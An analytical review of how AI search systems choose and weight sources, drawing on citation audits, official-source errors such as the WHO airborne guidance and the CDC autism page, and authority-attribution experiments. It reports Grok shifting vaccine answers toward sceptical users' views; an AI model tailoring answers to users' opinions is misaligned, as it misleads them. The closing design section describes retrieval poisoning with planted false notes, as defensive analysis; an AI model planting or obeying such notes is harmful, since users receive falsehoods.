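If two papers disagree and their texts are equally convincing, choosing the one with more citations is no worse than tossing a coin, even if citation counts are uninformative. Accuracy falls when a model follows citation counts over more reliable evidence in the text. Suppose a model would choose the right paper 80% of the time using the text alone and 50% of the time using citation counts alone. If it uses citation counts on 40% of questions and the text on the rest, it will be right 68% of the time. If choosing by citation count were right 60% of the time, overall accuracy would be 72%, and the loss would disappear only if it were right 80% of the time.

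Researchers could use the replication projects to run the missing test. They could give a model pairs of conflicting papers on questions that large replications have settled since the model was trained, leaving out anything published after each dispute ended. They would show each pair with its real citation counts, with the counts swapped, and with no counts, then compare how often the model reached the right conclusion.

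## What AI search systems cite

Experiments with swapped labels show that a source's name can change what a model chooses. To study what the public receives, researchers audit deployed systems. They put thousands of questions to these systems, or collect answers that users received, and count the sites cited. Whether those counts show a lean toward established outlets depends largely on what the researchers compare them with.

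Suppose a national newspaper gets 10% of readers' visits on some subject, supplies 30% of Google's top ten results, and published 2% of all the relevant pages. If an AI system gives it 20% of its citations, that is twice the newspaper's share of visits, two-thirds of its share of Google's results, and ten times its share of the relevant pages. The comparison with visits shows whether AI search would redirect readers' attention. The comparison with Google's results shows what changes when someone switches from ordinary search to AI search. The comparison with relevant pages shows whether small sources get citations in proportion to what they publish.

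### News citations go to a few outlets

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examines 24,069 conversations from a website where people compare the answers of two AI search systems. The answers, from March to May 2025, contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which were to news outlets.

| Provider | Top 20 outlets' share of news citations | Number of news outlets | Gini index |
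|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 |

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press 12.2%. Among outlets with a quality rating, 90–96% of each provider's citations went to highly rated ones. Right-leaning outlets received about 1% or less, and left-leaning outlets 15–26%. Yang classified outlets by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. Neither the quality nor the leaning of the news sources detectably affected which of two answers users preferred, so providers have little commercial reason to change which outlets they cite.

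The Gini index runs from 0, when every outlet gets the same number of citations, to 1, when one outlet gets them all. It can mislead anyone who cares about small sources, because it can rise when a system cites more of them. A system that cites ten large outlets ten times each has an index of 0. If it also cites ten small outlets once each, the index rises to 0.41. Similarly, Perplexity has a higher index than Google in the table because it cites many more outlets, most of them rarely, even though its top 20 outlets get a smaller share of its citations.

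### Compared with web traffic

Yang's figures show that news citations are concentrated, but people's reading is concentrated too. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared the two in 77 countries, using estimates of web traffic and a commercial count of how often five AI systems cite each news site. The measure was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which regulators use to assess mergers. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

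HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three outlets with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have an HHI of 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same concentration, here about 2.6. Unlike the Gini index, the HHI falls when a system adds small outlets to its citations.

The table shows the HHI of citations divided by the HHI of traffic, for the median country. In the second column, Carragher counts all outlets with the same owner as one outlet.

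| System | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

In the 42 countries with the best data, traffic is as concentrated as if about 5.8 owners shared it equally. At the ratio for Google AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, citations would be as concentrated as if 4.3 owners shared them equally.

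Carragher also estimated that concentration of ownership in the United States would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic went through AI Overviews and readers' attention followed the citations. That compares with 9.9% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Nobody has observed such a shift, and readers click on few of the links in AI answers.

Part of the measured increase may result from the small number of citations. If a system picked n citations at random in proportion to traffic, the expected HHI of its citations would be H + (10,000 − H)/n, where H is the HHI of traffic. For ten outlets with equal traffic, H is 1,000. Twenty random citations would have an expected HHI of 1,450, or 1.45 times that of traffic, while 1,000 citations would have an expected HHI of 1,009. Carragher acknowledges that some of the increase may be unavoidable because AI systems cite few sources.

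An outlet's popularity only partly explains how often AI systems cite it. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The rankings of two AI systems typically had a correlation of 0.65, but a shared link to traffic would account for only about 0.26. The systems therefore have something else in common, which could be a preference for certain outlets, similar search indexes, or the same paywalls.

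### Compared with ordinary search

Most AI systems cite less popular sites than Google's ordinary results do. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited, compared with 81–86% for the AI systems. On average, 53% of the sites that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of 55,393 queries that put the share missing from the first page at nearly 30%. An AI system can therefore reach a page that hardly anyone would scroll down to, such as the surveyor's post about the footbridge.

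The difference is largest for the most prominent source. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's products on 11,500 queries. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational sites. If developers are discounting marginal sources, the effect is too weak to make these products more conservative than ordinary search.

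The result depends on the search engine. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI systems, Google and Bing for *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. The table gives the median popularity rank of the sites each one showed, where 1 is the most popular site on the web.

| System | Median rank |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google (ordinary search) | 746 |
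| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing (ordinary search) | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

For five of the six AI systems, the median site was less popular than Google's, but for three of the six it was more popular than Bing's. Of all the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers. But when an AI system and an ordinary search engine showed the same site, it ranked first in the ordinary results 23% of the time on Bing and 15% of the time on Google.

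AI systems cite a wider range of sites than ordinary search across thousands of queries, but an individual user doesn't get more variety. The AI answers averaged 4.3 links, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary results, and 82% of Grok's answers had none. The wider range may also not extend to niche subjects. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared Google with four AI systems on 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, and found that the AI systems relied on a concentrated, shared set of sources for these subjects.

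These audits may already be out of date, because the companies have replaced many of the models. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, the overlap between the old and new pages was 18% for AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary search.

### From search results to the answer

AI systems could cite less popular sites than Google returns and still favor the popular sites among their own search results, if those results include many obscure pages. Checking this requires the search results that the model received. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) obtained them from 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which 613 people donated.

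The systems cited pages from higher-ranked sites than the search results as a whole. They often cited only a small share of the pages their searches returned, 13.3% for ChatGPT and 19.9% for Claude. Amani and colleagues describe the cited sites as more authoritative, but the ranking they used measures popularity. The comparison also does not control for relevance, so popular sites may have had better pages on the subject. The shopping experiments, which presented identical items under different site names, are stronger evidence that names matter, though they covered fewer kinds of question.

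A system can also cite a page and use little of it. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) split AI summaries into short factual statements and estimated how likely each cited page was to support each statement. They then compared each page's average with the average for all pages cited in the same summary.

| Type of source | Google AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|
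| Encyclopedias | +5.0 points | +2.2 points |
| Government | −3.5 points | −4.2 points |
| Social media and forums | −22.1 points | Too few to measure |

Social media and forums made up 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, compared with 13.4% of Google's ordinary results. They made up 8.5% of citations in AI Overviews, but the summaries contained much less from them than from the other pages listed. An operator who counted only the links would overestimate how much forums contribute. Government pages also supported less of the text than average, so the summaries favored encyclopedias more than official sources in general.

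Huang and colleagues stress that low coverage doesn't mean a source deserved more. A forum thread would score low if it supplied the one sentence that answers the question while Wikipedia supplied ten sentences of background. Their method also favors long pages, because it takes the best-matching passage from each. When they averaged over all passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. That could explain part of the gap for forums too, if many threads were short.

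### Compared with all the relevant documents

Search results are already a selection, so an AI system could match them and still give a lopsided picture. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the full set of documents in advance. It uses 200 medical questions with 3,169 relevant studies, and gives each study a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly it supports one side or the other. For each question, it then compares the average score of the studies a research agent opened with the average for all the studies.

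The two averages differed by 0.17 on a typical question. Listing the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones moved the average of the opened studies by 0.24, though the evidence was the same. The resulting report could cite every source accurately and still reach the wrong overall conclusion.

Xiao and colleagues partly correct for this by giving more weight to studies the agent was unlikely to open, which reduced the typical error to 0.16. The correction requires a log of the agent's chance of choosing each document, which an outside auditor of a commercial product doesn't have. On the open web, nobody has a complete list of relevant pages either. Even the full average describes only the chosen documents, and Xiao and colleagues do not treat it as the truth.

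### Local outlets and state media

AI search systems often cite few local sources when people ask in English. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected 1,920 responses to health queries in 12 countries and counted citations to sites with the country's own web ending, such as .au. For English queries, the local share of citations was 48.2% in Australia and 41.3% in the United Kingdom, but 8.5% in Norway, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. Asking in the local language raised the share from 16.6% to 57.5% in Japan and from 2.7% to 36.4% in South Korea.

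Web endings are a crude measure of whether a source is local, since many local organisations use .com or .org. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health answers, found that 2.5% of citations in Twi, a language of Ghana, went to sites with national web endings. The share rose to 37.6% when the researchers also counted pages written in Twi on other sites. ChatGPT cited no sources in a third of its Twi responses. Zha and Chang say they can't tell whether AI Overviews pass over good local health sites or whether few such sites exist.

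Prompting in the local language can also bring in more state media. Carragher found that state-controlled outlets made up 16.7% of citations when people asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. The study examined 2,961 citations, across 16 countries, of a country's own outlets in response to prompts in its national language. Relative to their share of web traffic, state-controlled outlets were cited 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets of similar size (1.01 times their traffic share, compared with 0.61).

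Two countries account for most of this result. In China, the systems cited state outlets at 1.37 times their share of traffic and the matched commercial outlets at 0.59 times. In Russia the figures were 0.78 and 0.64, so the systems cited state media less than their traffic would predict, and commercial outlets even less. When Carragher gave each country equal weight, the data from ten countries were too sparse to show a preference for state media. The larger, mostly English dataset showed no such preference.

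Public broadcasters are also established and often have official backing, but in the median country all five systems gave them less than their share of traffic. The shortfall was statistically significant only for Copilot and Gemini. The state-media finding doesn't show that AI search favors official outlets everywhere, though it is a good reason to examine Chinese and Russian answers closely.

### One citation count, several possible causes

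An AI system might never cite a particular local newspaper for any of several reasons. The developers may have told the model to avoid small outlets, or the model may have learned to. The search index may not include the newspaper. Its publisher may block the AI company's crawler, or a rival newspaper may have sold the company access to its articles. The newspaper may also be unreliable. The citation count is zero in every case, and Yang says that an observational study of these systems can't pinpoint the causes.

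Blocking has a large effect on Gemini. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and Nature, that appeared regularly in both ordinary search and AI Overviews but never in Gemini. All of them block Google-Extended, the setting that lets sites keep their content out of Gemini. Gemini's preference for less popular sites is therefore partly due to publishers' choices, and blocking may also help explain why Gemini cites public broadcasters so rarely. Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, yet sites that use it were less likely to appear there too.

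The search index can matter just as much. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but Amani and colleagues report that both sites were absent from Claude's. An auditor who saw only Claude's answers could wrongly conclude that the model discounts forums.

Commercial agreements are harder to see from outside. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, warn that their BBC-based test favors companies with freer access to the BBC's pages. An agreement with Reuters could raise Reuters' share of citations even if the model didn't rate it as more reliable. Ownership is another commercial influence. YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, was the most-cited site in Google's health answers in the United States, ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the World Health Organization.

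Some obscure sites deserve to lose citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on pages that four AI search systems had cited. On several little-known sites, including one with 62 cited pages, the detector classified every page as AI-generated. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that hadn't yet taken place. The overview listed several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said he had won. A stronger discount on social media would probably have prevented that error.

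Researchers can rule out some of these causes. They can check whether a publisher blocks crawlers and use donated conversations to see whether a page reached the model. If it did, they can test whether the site's name mattered by changing it and keeping the text the same. Usually only the company can say whether someone set a discount earlier, in the index or the ranking formula.

### Citations and correct answers

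Concentrating citations in a few outlets lowers accuracy only when the omitted outlets had correct information that the cited ones lacked. If 50 newspapers print the same Reuters report, citing Reuters 50 times loses no information. Leaving out the one blog with the surveyor's report of the closed footbridge loses the answer, but a single missing citation has no visible effect on a concentration index.

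Citations also don't show everything a model used. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the statements in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite. A small site may therefore supply a fact while a better-known site gets the link, which harms the small site but not the accuracy of the answer.

Search systems that use very different sources can cover a similar number of topics. Kirsten and colleagues listed the main topics that came up for each query and found that the AI systems covered 71–78% of them, compared with 78% for Google's ordinary results. But the AI systems and Google shared only 60–68% of topics on a typical query, and these figures don't measure accuracy.

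In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC reports published the same day in six languages. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. When the researchers turned off web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, so the answers depended heavily on the search results. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. For the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details from the Hindi reports.

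Over 70% of all errors occurred because chatbots failed to find the right source, and chatbots that found it nearly always answered correctly. This is good evidence that missing local reporting can produce wrong answers. It doesn't show that discounting low-ranked sources caused the errors, since BBC Hindi is a well-known outlet that search engines index thoroughly. Suzgun and colleagues expect accuracy to be lower for less prominent outlets, but they did not test any.

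## When the official or established source is wrong

Discounting by source changes the view a user receives only when the favored source and the discounted one disagree. The argument that this tilts AI systems toward official positions has four steps:

1. On most disputed questions, an official body is more likely to be right than the people who contradict it.
2. When it is wrong, everyone who relies on it repeats the error.
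3. Corrections often begin with people of lower standing.
4. A discount on those people therefore costs most before the official body accepts the correction. Afterwards the official page also has the right answer, and the discount costs little.

If the fourth step is right, ordinary benchmarks will miss much of the loss in accuracy. Test writers usually take their answer keys from what is accepted at the time, so a system that repeats an uncorrected official error is marked correct.

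### The World Health Organization on airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) said in a graphic that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and that the droplets carrying the virus were too heavy to hang in the air. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has a copy among its exhibits. The table shows how the WHO's position changed, based on WHO documents, the timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads* and a review by Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research firm.

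| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne |
| 29 March 2020 | Airborne spread may be possible during certain medical procedures, such as intubation |
| 9 July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible in some outbreaks, but the evidence is not definitive |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosols (fine airborne particles) can transmit the virus in certain settings, such as crowded, poorly ventilated rooms |
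| By April 2022 | Aerosols can stay suspended in the air or travel beyond conversational distance |

The WHO took 103 days to concede that airborne spread was possible outside medical procedures, and 206 days to reach its October position.

The droplet theory had some support in March 2020. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), the technical brief of 29 March, cites an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases that reported no airborne transmission. It also cites a laboratory experiment that found the virus in aerosols for up to three hours, but gives this little weight because the machine that made the aerosols did not resemble a human cough. The brief was still more cautious than WHO's graphic from the day before, so readers could see at the time that the graphic was too certain. An AI system that weights documents by their source would treat the two alike.

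The second step of the argument holds only partly here. The brief lists Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom among the countries with similar guidance, and a system that counted each country separately might have mistaken a shared assumption for independent confirmation. But according to the brief, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for any care of COVID-19 patients, so a system could have found the disagreement by reading only official pages.

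The scientists who pressed for the correction had less authority than the WHO, but they were not marginal figures. Medical Brief reports that Lidia Morawska, an aerosol scientist, contacted dozens of colleagues in March 2020. The group emailed two senior WHO officials on 1 April and met WHO staff by video two days later. In July, 239 researchers signed an open letter, and the WHO revised its guidance the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Health Organization acknowledges that coronavirus can linger in the air* (2020). A rule that put the WHO above every other source would have overridden these scientists' journal articles, even though a filter against personal blogs would have let them through.

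Experts disagree about how much harm the delay did. Dale Fisher, who chaired the steering committee of a WHO outbreak network, told reporters that confusion over airborne spread had no defining effect on the pandemic. But the revised July guidance added practical advice to avoid enclosed spaces with poor ventilation. An assistant that deferred to the WHO in May would have had no reason to give that advice. Today's chatbots didn't exist in 2020, so the case shows only how an official error could pass through such a system.

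### Facebook's rule against the man-made claim

Facebook used official advice to decide which claims about COVID-19 to remove. On 8 February 2021, in a later addition to the company post *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), it announced that it would remove claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". The company had consulted the WHO and other health organisations, and described the claims on its list as debunked. It could also remove groups and pages that kept sharing them.

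Facebook withdrew the rule on 26 May, 107 days later, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. WTTW's *Facebook Won’t Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made* describes growing international pressure to investigate the origin, including whether the virus came from a laboratory.

When Facebook withdrew the ban, it decided only that it should stop deleting the claim, which doesn't prove that the claim is true. The claim that people made the virus also differs from the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, because a laboratory can leak a natural virus. The May update left in place the February ban on claims that vaccines cause autism or don't work.

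Such a rule hides the fact that a question is still open. In March 2021, scientists had not settled the origin of the virus, and anyone who asked should have been told so. A system that learned about the subject only from posts the rule allowed would have found more agreement than existed, because Facebook had deleted some of the disagreement. A test with only "true" and "false" in its answer key can't detect this error. The system would need to report how certain the evidence is, which it can't do accurately if it never sees the deleted claims.

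### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025, the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in a way that departed from the research, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The page had said that studies showed no link between the two. The new version says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. It adds that studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

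CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the health department had made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). CIDRAP News' *Words matter* attributes the change to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines.

The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is strong, though the CDC page's new wording sounds cautious because no study can exclude every conceivable effect. The page also omits some of that evidence. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The study found no significant difference in autism risk between children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and those who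 did not. The CDC's updated summary of the evidence on that vaccine doesn't cite it.

This reverses the third step of the argument, because here the people correcting the official body had the established research on their side. Before the change, a system that trusted government pages would have given the same answer as one that trusted published studies. Afterwards, their answers could differ, even though no new study had overturned the old ones.

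The CDC page could easily rank first under the weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested, which were 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages and 0.75 for established news. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the CDC page, which is about exactly that question, has a similarity of 0.90. Multiplying that by the page's weight gives a score of 0.81. The Danish paper, written for specialists, might have a similarity of 0.80 and would score 0.76. A news report explaining that the page is wrong could score no more than 0.75, even if it matched the question perfectly.

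Lowering the rating of the whole CDC site would cause other errors. Doctors and public health advocates told CIDRAP News that the agency could no longer be trusted, but a researcher quoted by The Transmitter said most of its other autism pages remained accurate. An AI system that uses one rating for the whole site must either trust the false page or discount the accurate ones.

Mistakes on this subject could affect people's health. CIDRAP News reports that a 2026 study in Science found the revised wording could discourage people from vaccinating.

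### How chatbots answer questions about vaccines

Nobody appears to have published a test of how chatbots handle the revised CDC page. The closest evidence is an audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026), which scored six assistants' answers about vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). The researchers also varied how the user described their views, from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting.

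GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma scored between 9.62 and 10 when the user stated no view. Claude scored 8.44 with no stated view and at least 9.87 whenever the user stated one. Grok scored 6.98 with no stated view, 5.21 with strongly sceptical users and 3.71 with moderately sceptical ones. One AI judge produced all the scores, so small differences mean little, but Grok's gap is large.

So ten months after the official page changed, most of the assistants still agreed with the research. The audit doesn't show why. They may have compared the page with the studies and rejected it, or they may have learned the answer from older text and never looked at the page. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a model that ignores a new official page when it is wrong may also ignore one that corrects a real mistake.

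An AI's answers can shift for reasons other than a lean toward official sources. Grok's answers shifted with the user's opinion, and a stronger preference for official pages would not reliably correct this while the CDC's page was encouraging doubt.

Assistants can also spread an official error by recommending the source that contains it. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that chatbots tended to answer conspiracy theories with facts and often encouraged users to consult verified sources. That advice is usually good, but a parent who followed it to the CDC's vaccine page would find a statement that contradicts the research.

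### Putting the WHO's name on a claim

*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) reports a June 2026 experiment on whether an official name changes a model's position. The researchers asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own answer. The researchers showed the model this counter-claim and falsely attributed it to one of four sources: an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a Johns Hopkins professor or the WHO. They also described the evidence behind it in four ways, from a pilot study of 24 people to a large, replicated trial.

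Four of the claims were clearly false, including one that childhood vaccines cause autism by halting a process in the developing brain. On average across these claims and all four levels of evidence, the models shifted further toward agreeing with them as the source became more authoritative. When the source was the WHO, the shift was 1 to 2 points, so a model that began at "strongly disagree" would still be at "disagree" or "somewhat disagree".

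Qi and Lerman's main text nevertheless describes the models as nearly immune to false claims. Their summary measure explains much of the difference:

trust elasticity = movement toward the counter-claim / (authority level × evidence level)

The WHO and the strongest trial each count as level 4, so a 2-point movement is divided by 16 and scores only 0.125. A low score can mean either that the model barely moved or that it moved noticeably for a very strong source. The averages also don't show variation. For example, no combination of source and evidence moved Qwen3.5-9B toward the vaccine claim.

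Another four claims were broadly defensible but worded too absolutely, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day has "zero additional" benefits over 7,500. For these, agreement with the original claim instead fell as the source's authority rose. Llama-3.3-70B's agreement fell by about 3 points when the source was the WHO.

An appendix describes this as a backfire, as if the models had resisted the WHO. The main analysis counts it as persuasion, which makes more sense. The models had often agreed with the absolutist claims at first, so the "WHO" counter-claim contradicted their initial view, and moving away from the original claim meant moving toward the counter-claim. Both results are therefore consistent with deference to the official name.

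Moving away from an absolute claim isn't always an improvement either. One original claim was that static stretching before intense exercise doesn't improve performance and may increase the risk of injury. Qwen's counter-claim was that it significantly enhances performance. A model that switched to the second claim because an official source supported it would have replaced an overstatement with a worse error.

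Some deference is reasonable, since a real WHO statement backed by a large trial would be strong evidence, but it is harder to justify when the evidence is weak. Qi and Lerman compared higher- and lower-ranked sources that cited only the two weakest kinds of study. On the vaccine claim, the higher-ranked source moved Llama more in all eight comparisons, GPT-4o in six and Grok-3 in four. This resembles the CDC case, where an official body raises doubts about vaccines without strong evidence.

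The experiment covered only 12 claims, and each model argued against counter-claims it had written itself, so differences between models partly reflect differences in those counter-claims. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Llama-3.3 are also old models. But the result fits another finding, that most models tend to rank government agencies above individuals when two claims differ only in their source. Together, these findings make it likely that source preferences affect the positions models take as well as the sources they cite. A full test would switch a discount on low-ranked sources on and off in a working search system and compare its answers to questions where official and unofficial sources disagree.

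### When deference pays

Suppose an official body is wrong on a share e of disputed questions, each with two possible answers. A system usually follows the official answer but sometimes sides with the critics. It does so on a share d of the questions where the official body is wrong and a share f of those where it is right. Siding with the critics raises accuracy only if

d / f > (1 − e) / e

If the official body is wrong 3% of the time, overruling it improves accuracy only if the system is more than 32 times as likely to overrule a wrong official statement as a right one. On 1,000 questions, a system that caught 60% of the errors would gain 18 correct answers. If it also overruled 3% of the correct statements, it would lose 29, so it would have done better to defer every time.

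This is the strongest argument for deference, because few systems could be that selective. But the required ratio falls quickly as official errors become more common, to only 4 at an error rate of 20%. Error rates are probably higher for new diseases and newly rewritten pages than for settled subjects, so a fixed amount of deference will be too weak for some questions or too strong for others. The rates here are invented, and an organisation's overall record would not give the right rate for a particular page.

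Deference to official sources can do the most harm early in a crisis, and also the most good. While the WHO was wrong about airborne spread, people were claiming that drinking bleach cured the virus. Rosen reports that by mid-April 2020 Facebook had removed hundreds of thousands of posts that could lead to imminent physical harm. In March it had put warnings on about 40 million posts based on some 4,000 fact-checking articles, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. Repetition on that scale could easily mislead a system that counts each post as independent evidence.

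The aerosol scientists and the people selling bleach both contradicted official advice, so disagreement with the WHO was not enough to tell them apart. Choosing dissenters by credentials would have worked better in 2020 than choosing them by popularity, but officials can give critics credentials. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a group of more than 320 autism scientists, told KFF Health News that the people Kennedy had chosen for the CDC's vaccine-safety review included several with a long record of opposing vaccines.

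One partly neutral test is how much harm would result if people acted on the dissenting view and it was wrong. If the aerosol scientists had been wrong, people who followed their advice would have opened windows unnecessarily, whereas people who believed the bleach sellers risked poisoning themselves. A system can therefore mention a low-risk precaution on much weaker evidence than it should require for a dangerous treatment. This test doesn't help with questions such as the origin of the virus, where the user only wants to know what is true.

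Shared errors are the main argument against simple deference. If three sources are each wrong 3% of the time and err independently, all three will be wrong on about one question in 37,000. If all three copy the WHO, they will all be wrong on the same 3% of questions, and a user who checks one against another won't find the error. An assistant that gives millions of people the same official answer adds another copy. It may also slow the correction by showing fewer people the evidence against that answer, though the three cases don't measure this.

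### The dispute over who rates sources

Independent ratings could reduce a system's dependence on official bodies, but one rater in the United States, NewsGuard, is in a dispute with the government. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demanded records of NewsGuard's rating methods, customers and communications back to 2018.

The FTC's stated concern is advertising boycotts. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson explains that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use lists of unsuitable publishers to decide where to place ads. He argues that the investigation was not retaliation, because the agency had sent similar demands to advertising agencies, trade associations and other groups. In 2024, before becoming chairman, he had said that NewsGuard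 led boycotts to censor conservative and independent media.

NewsGuard calls the investigation punishment for its journalism. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard says its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. It sued the FTC in February 2026. FIRE (2026), the free-speech foundation representing it, argues that the First Amendment protects the ratings as journalism. NewsGuard also objects to a condition the FTC placed on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, saying the condition effectively bars Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

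On 16 April 2026, the FTC dropped its demand for records, saying that a settlement with three other advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made them unnecessary. The settlement stops those companies from directing clients' spending based on views about news outlets' accuracy or journalistic standards, unless the client explicitly asks. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew its demands to two other groups that track misinformation. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse by cutting it off from more customers.

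A federal judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, and it appealed. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeal judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

The case will not decide whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate, because advertisers could collude using accurate ratings and a government could retaliate against a rater whose scores were biased. Even a rater that applies the same standards to every outlet can mark down more outlets on one side than the other, as the Icelandic reviewers may have done.

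The restrictions apply to advertising companies, so AI developers can still use the ratings. But a developer who relies on one rater depends on that company's income and independence. NewsGuard says its legal costs have exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. There is no sign that it has changed its scores in response, and Ferguson notes that NewsGuard didn't claim any change in what it publishes. A developer who prefers government domains depends on whoever controls them, as the CDC's page shows. In some countries, AI systems already cite state-controlled outlets more often when people ask in the national language.

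## Designs that keep marginal sources in use

Governments can rewrite official pages and rating companies can lose their customers, so a system that relies on either needs a way to use low-ranked sources when they are right. Designers have proposed several methods, but each lets in some planted text that a strict filter would keep out.

### Reserved places for untrusted content

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved context untrusted notes may fill, instead of lowering their scores. Suppose a memory system passes ten notes to the model and reserves three places for untrusted ones. It ranks trusted and untrusted notes separately by similarity to the question, then takes the seven best trusted notes and the three best untrusted ones. An attacker who writes 50 false notes can fill only three places, however closely the notes match the question. A true note from an untrusted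 channel gets in if it is one of the three best untrusted notes, even if hundreds of trusted notes match the question better.

The weakness is that three false notes are enough to exclude the true one. The table applies when the true note is untrusted and matches the question better than any trusted note.

| False notes that match better than the true one | False notes read, no limit | False notes read, three places reserved | True note read, no limit | True note read, three places reserved |
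|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 10 | 3 | No | No |

Without a limit, the attacker would need ten notes to do the same. An operator could make this harder by allowing only one note per site or author.

Karunanidhi has not built the limit, and it would probably restore little accuracy by itself, judging by the published measurements. A limit of three places would have admitted all the false notes in the main attack, which filled only three of the 15 places. Even a limit of one might not be enough, because accuracy was only 0.475 when the stronger trust weight cut the false notes to an average of 1.3 places.

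A tight limit can also remove evidence. In the test with untrusted evidence, untrusted notes filled about half the places when the trust weight was off, so a limit of three in ten would have excluded some of them.

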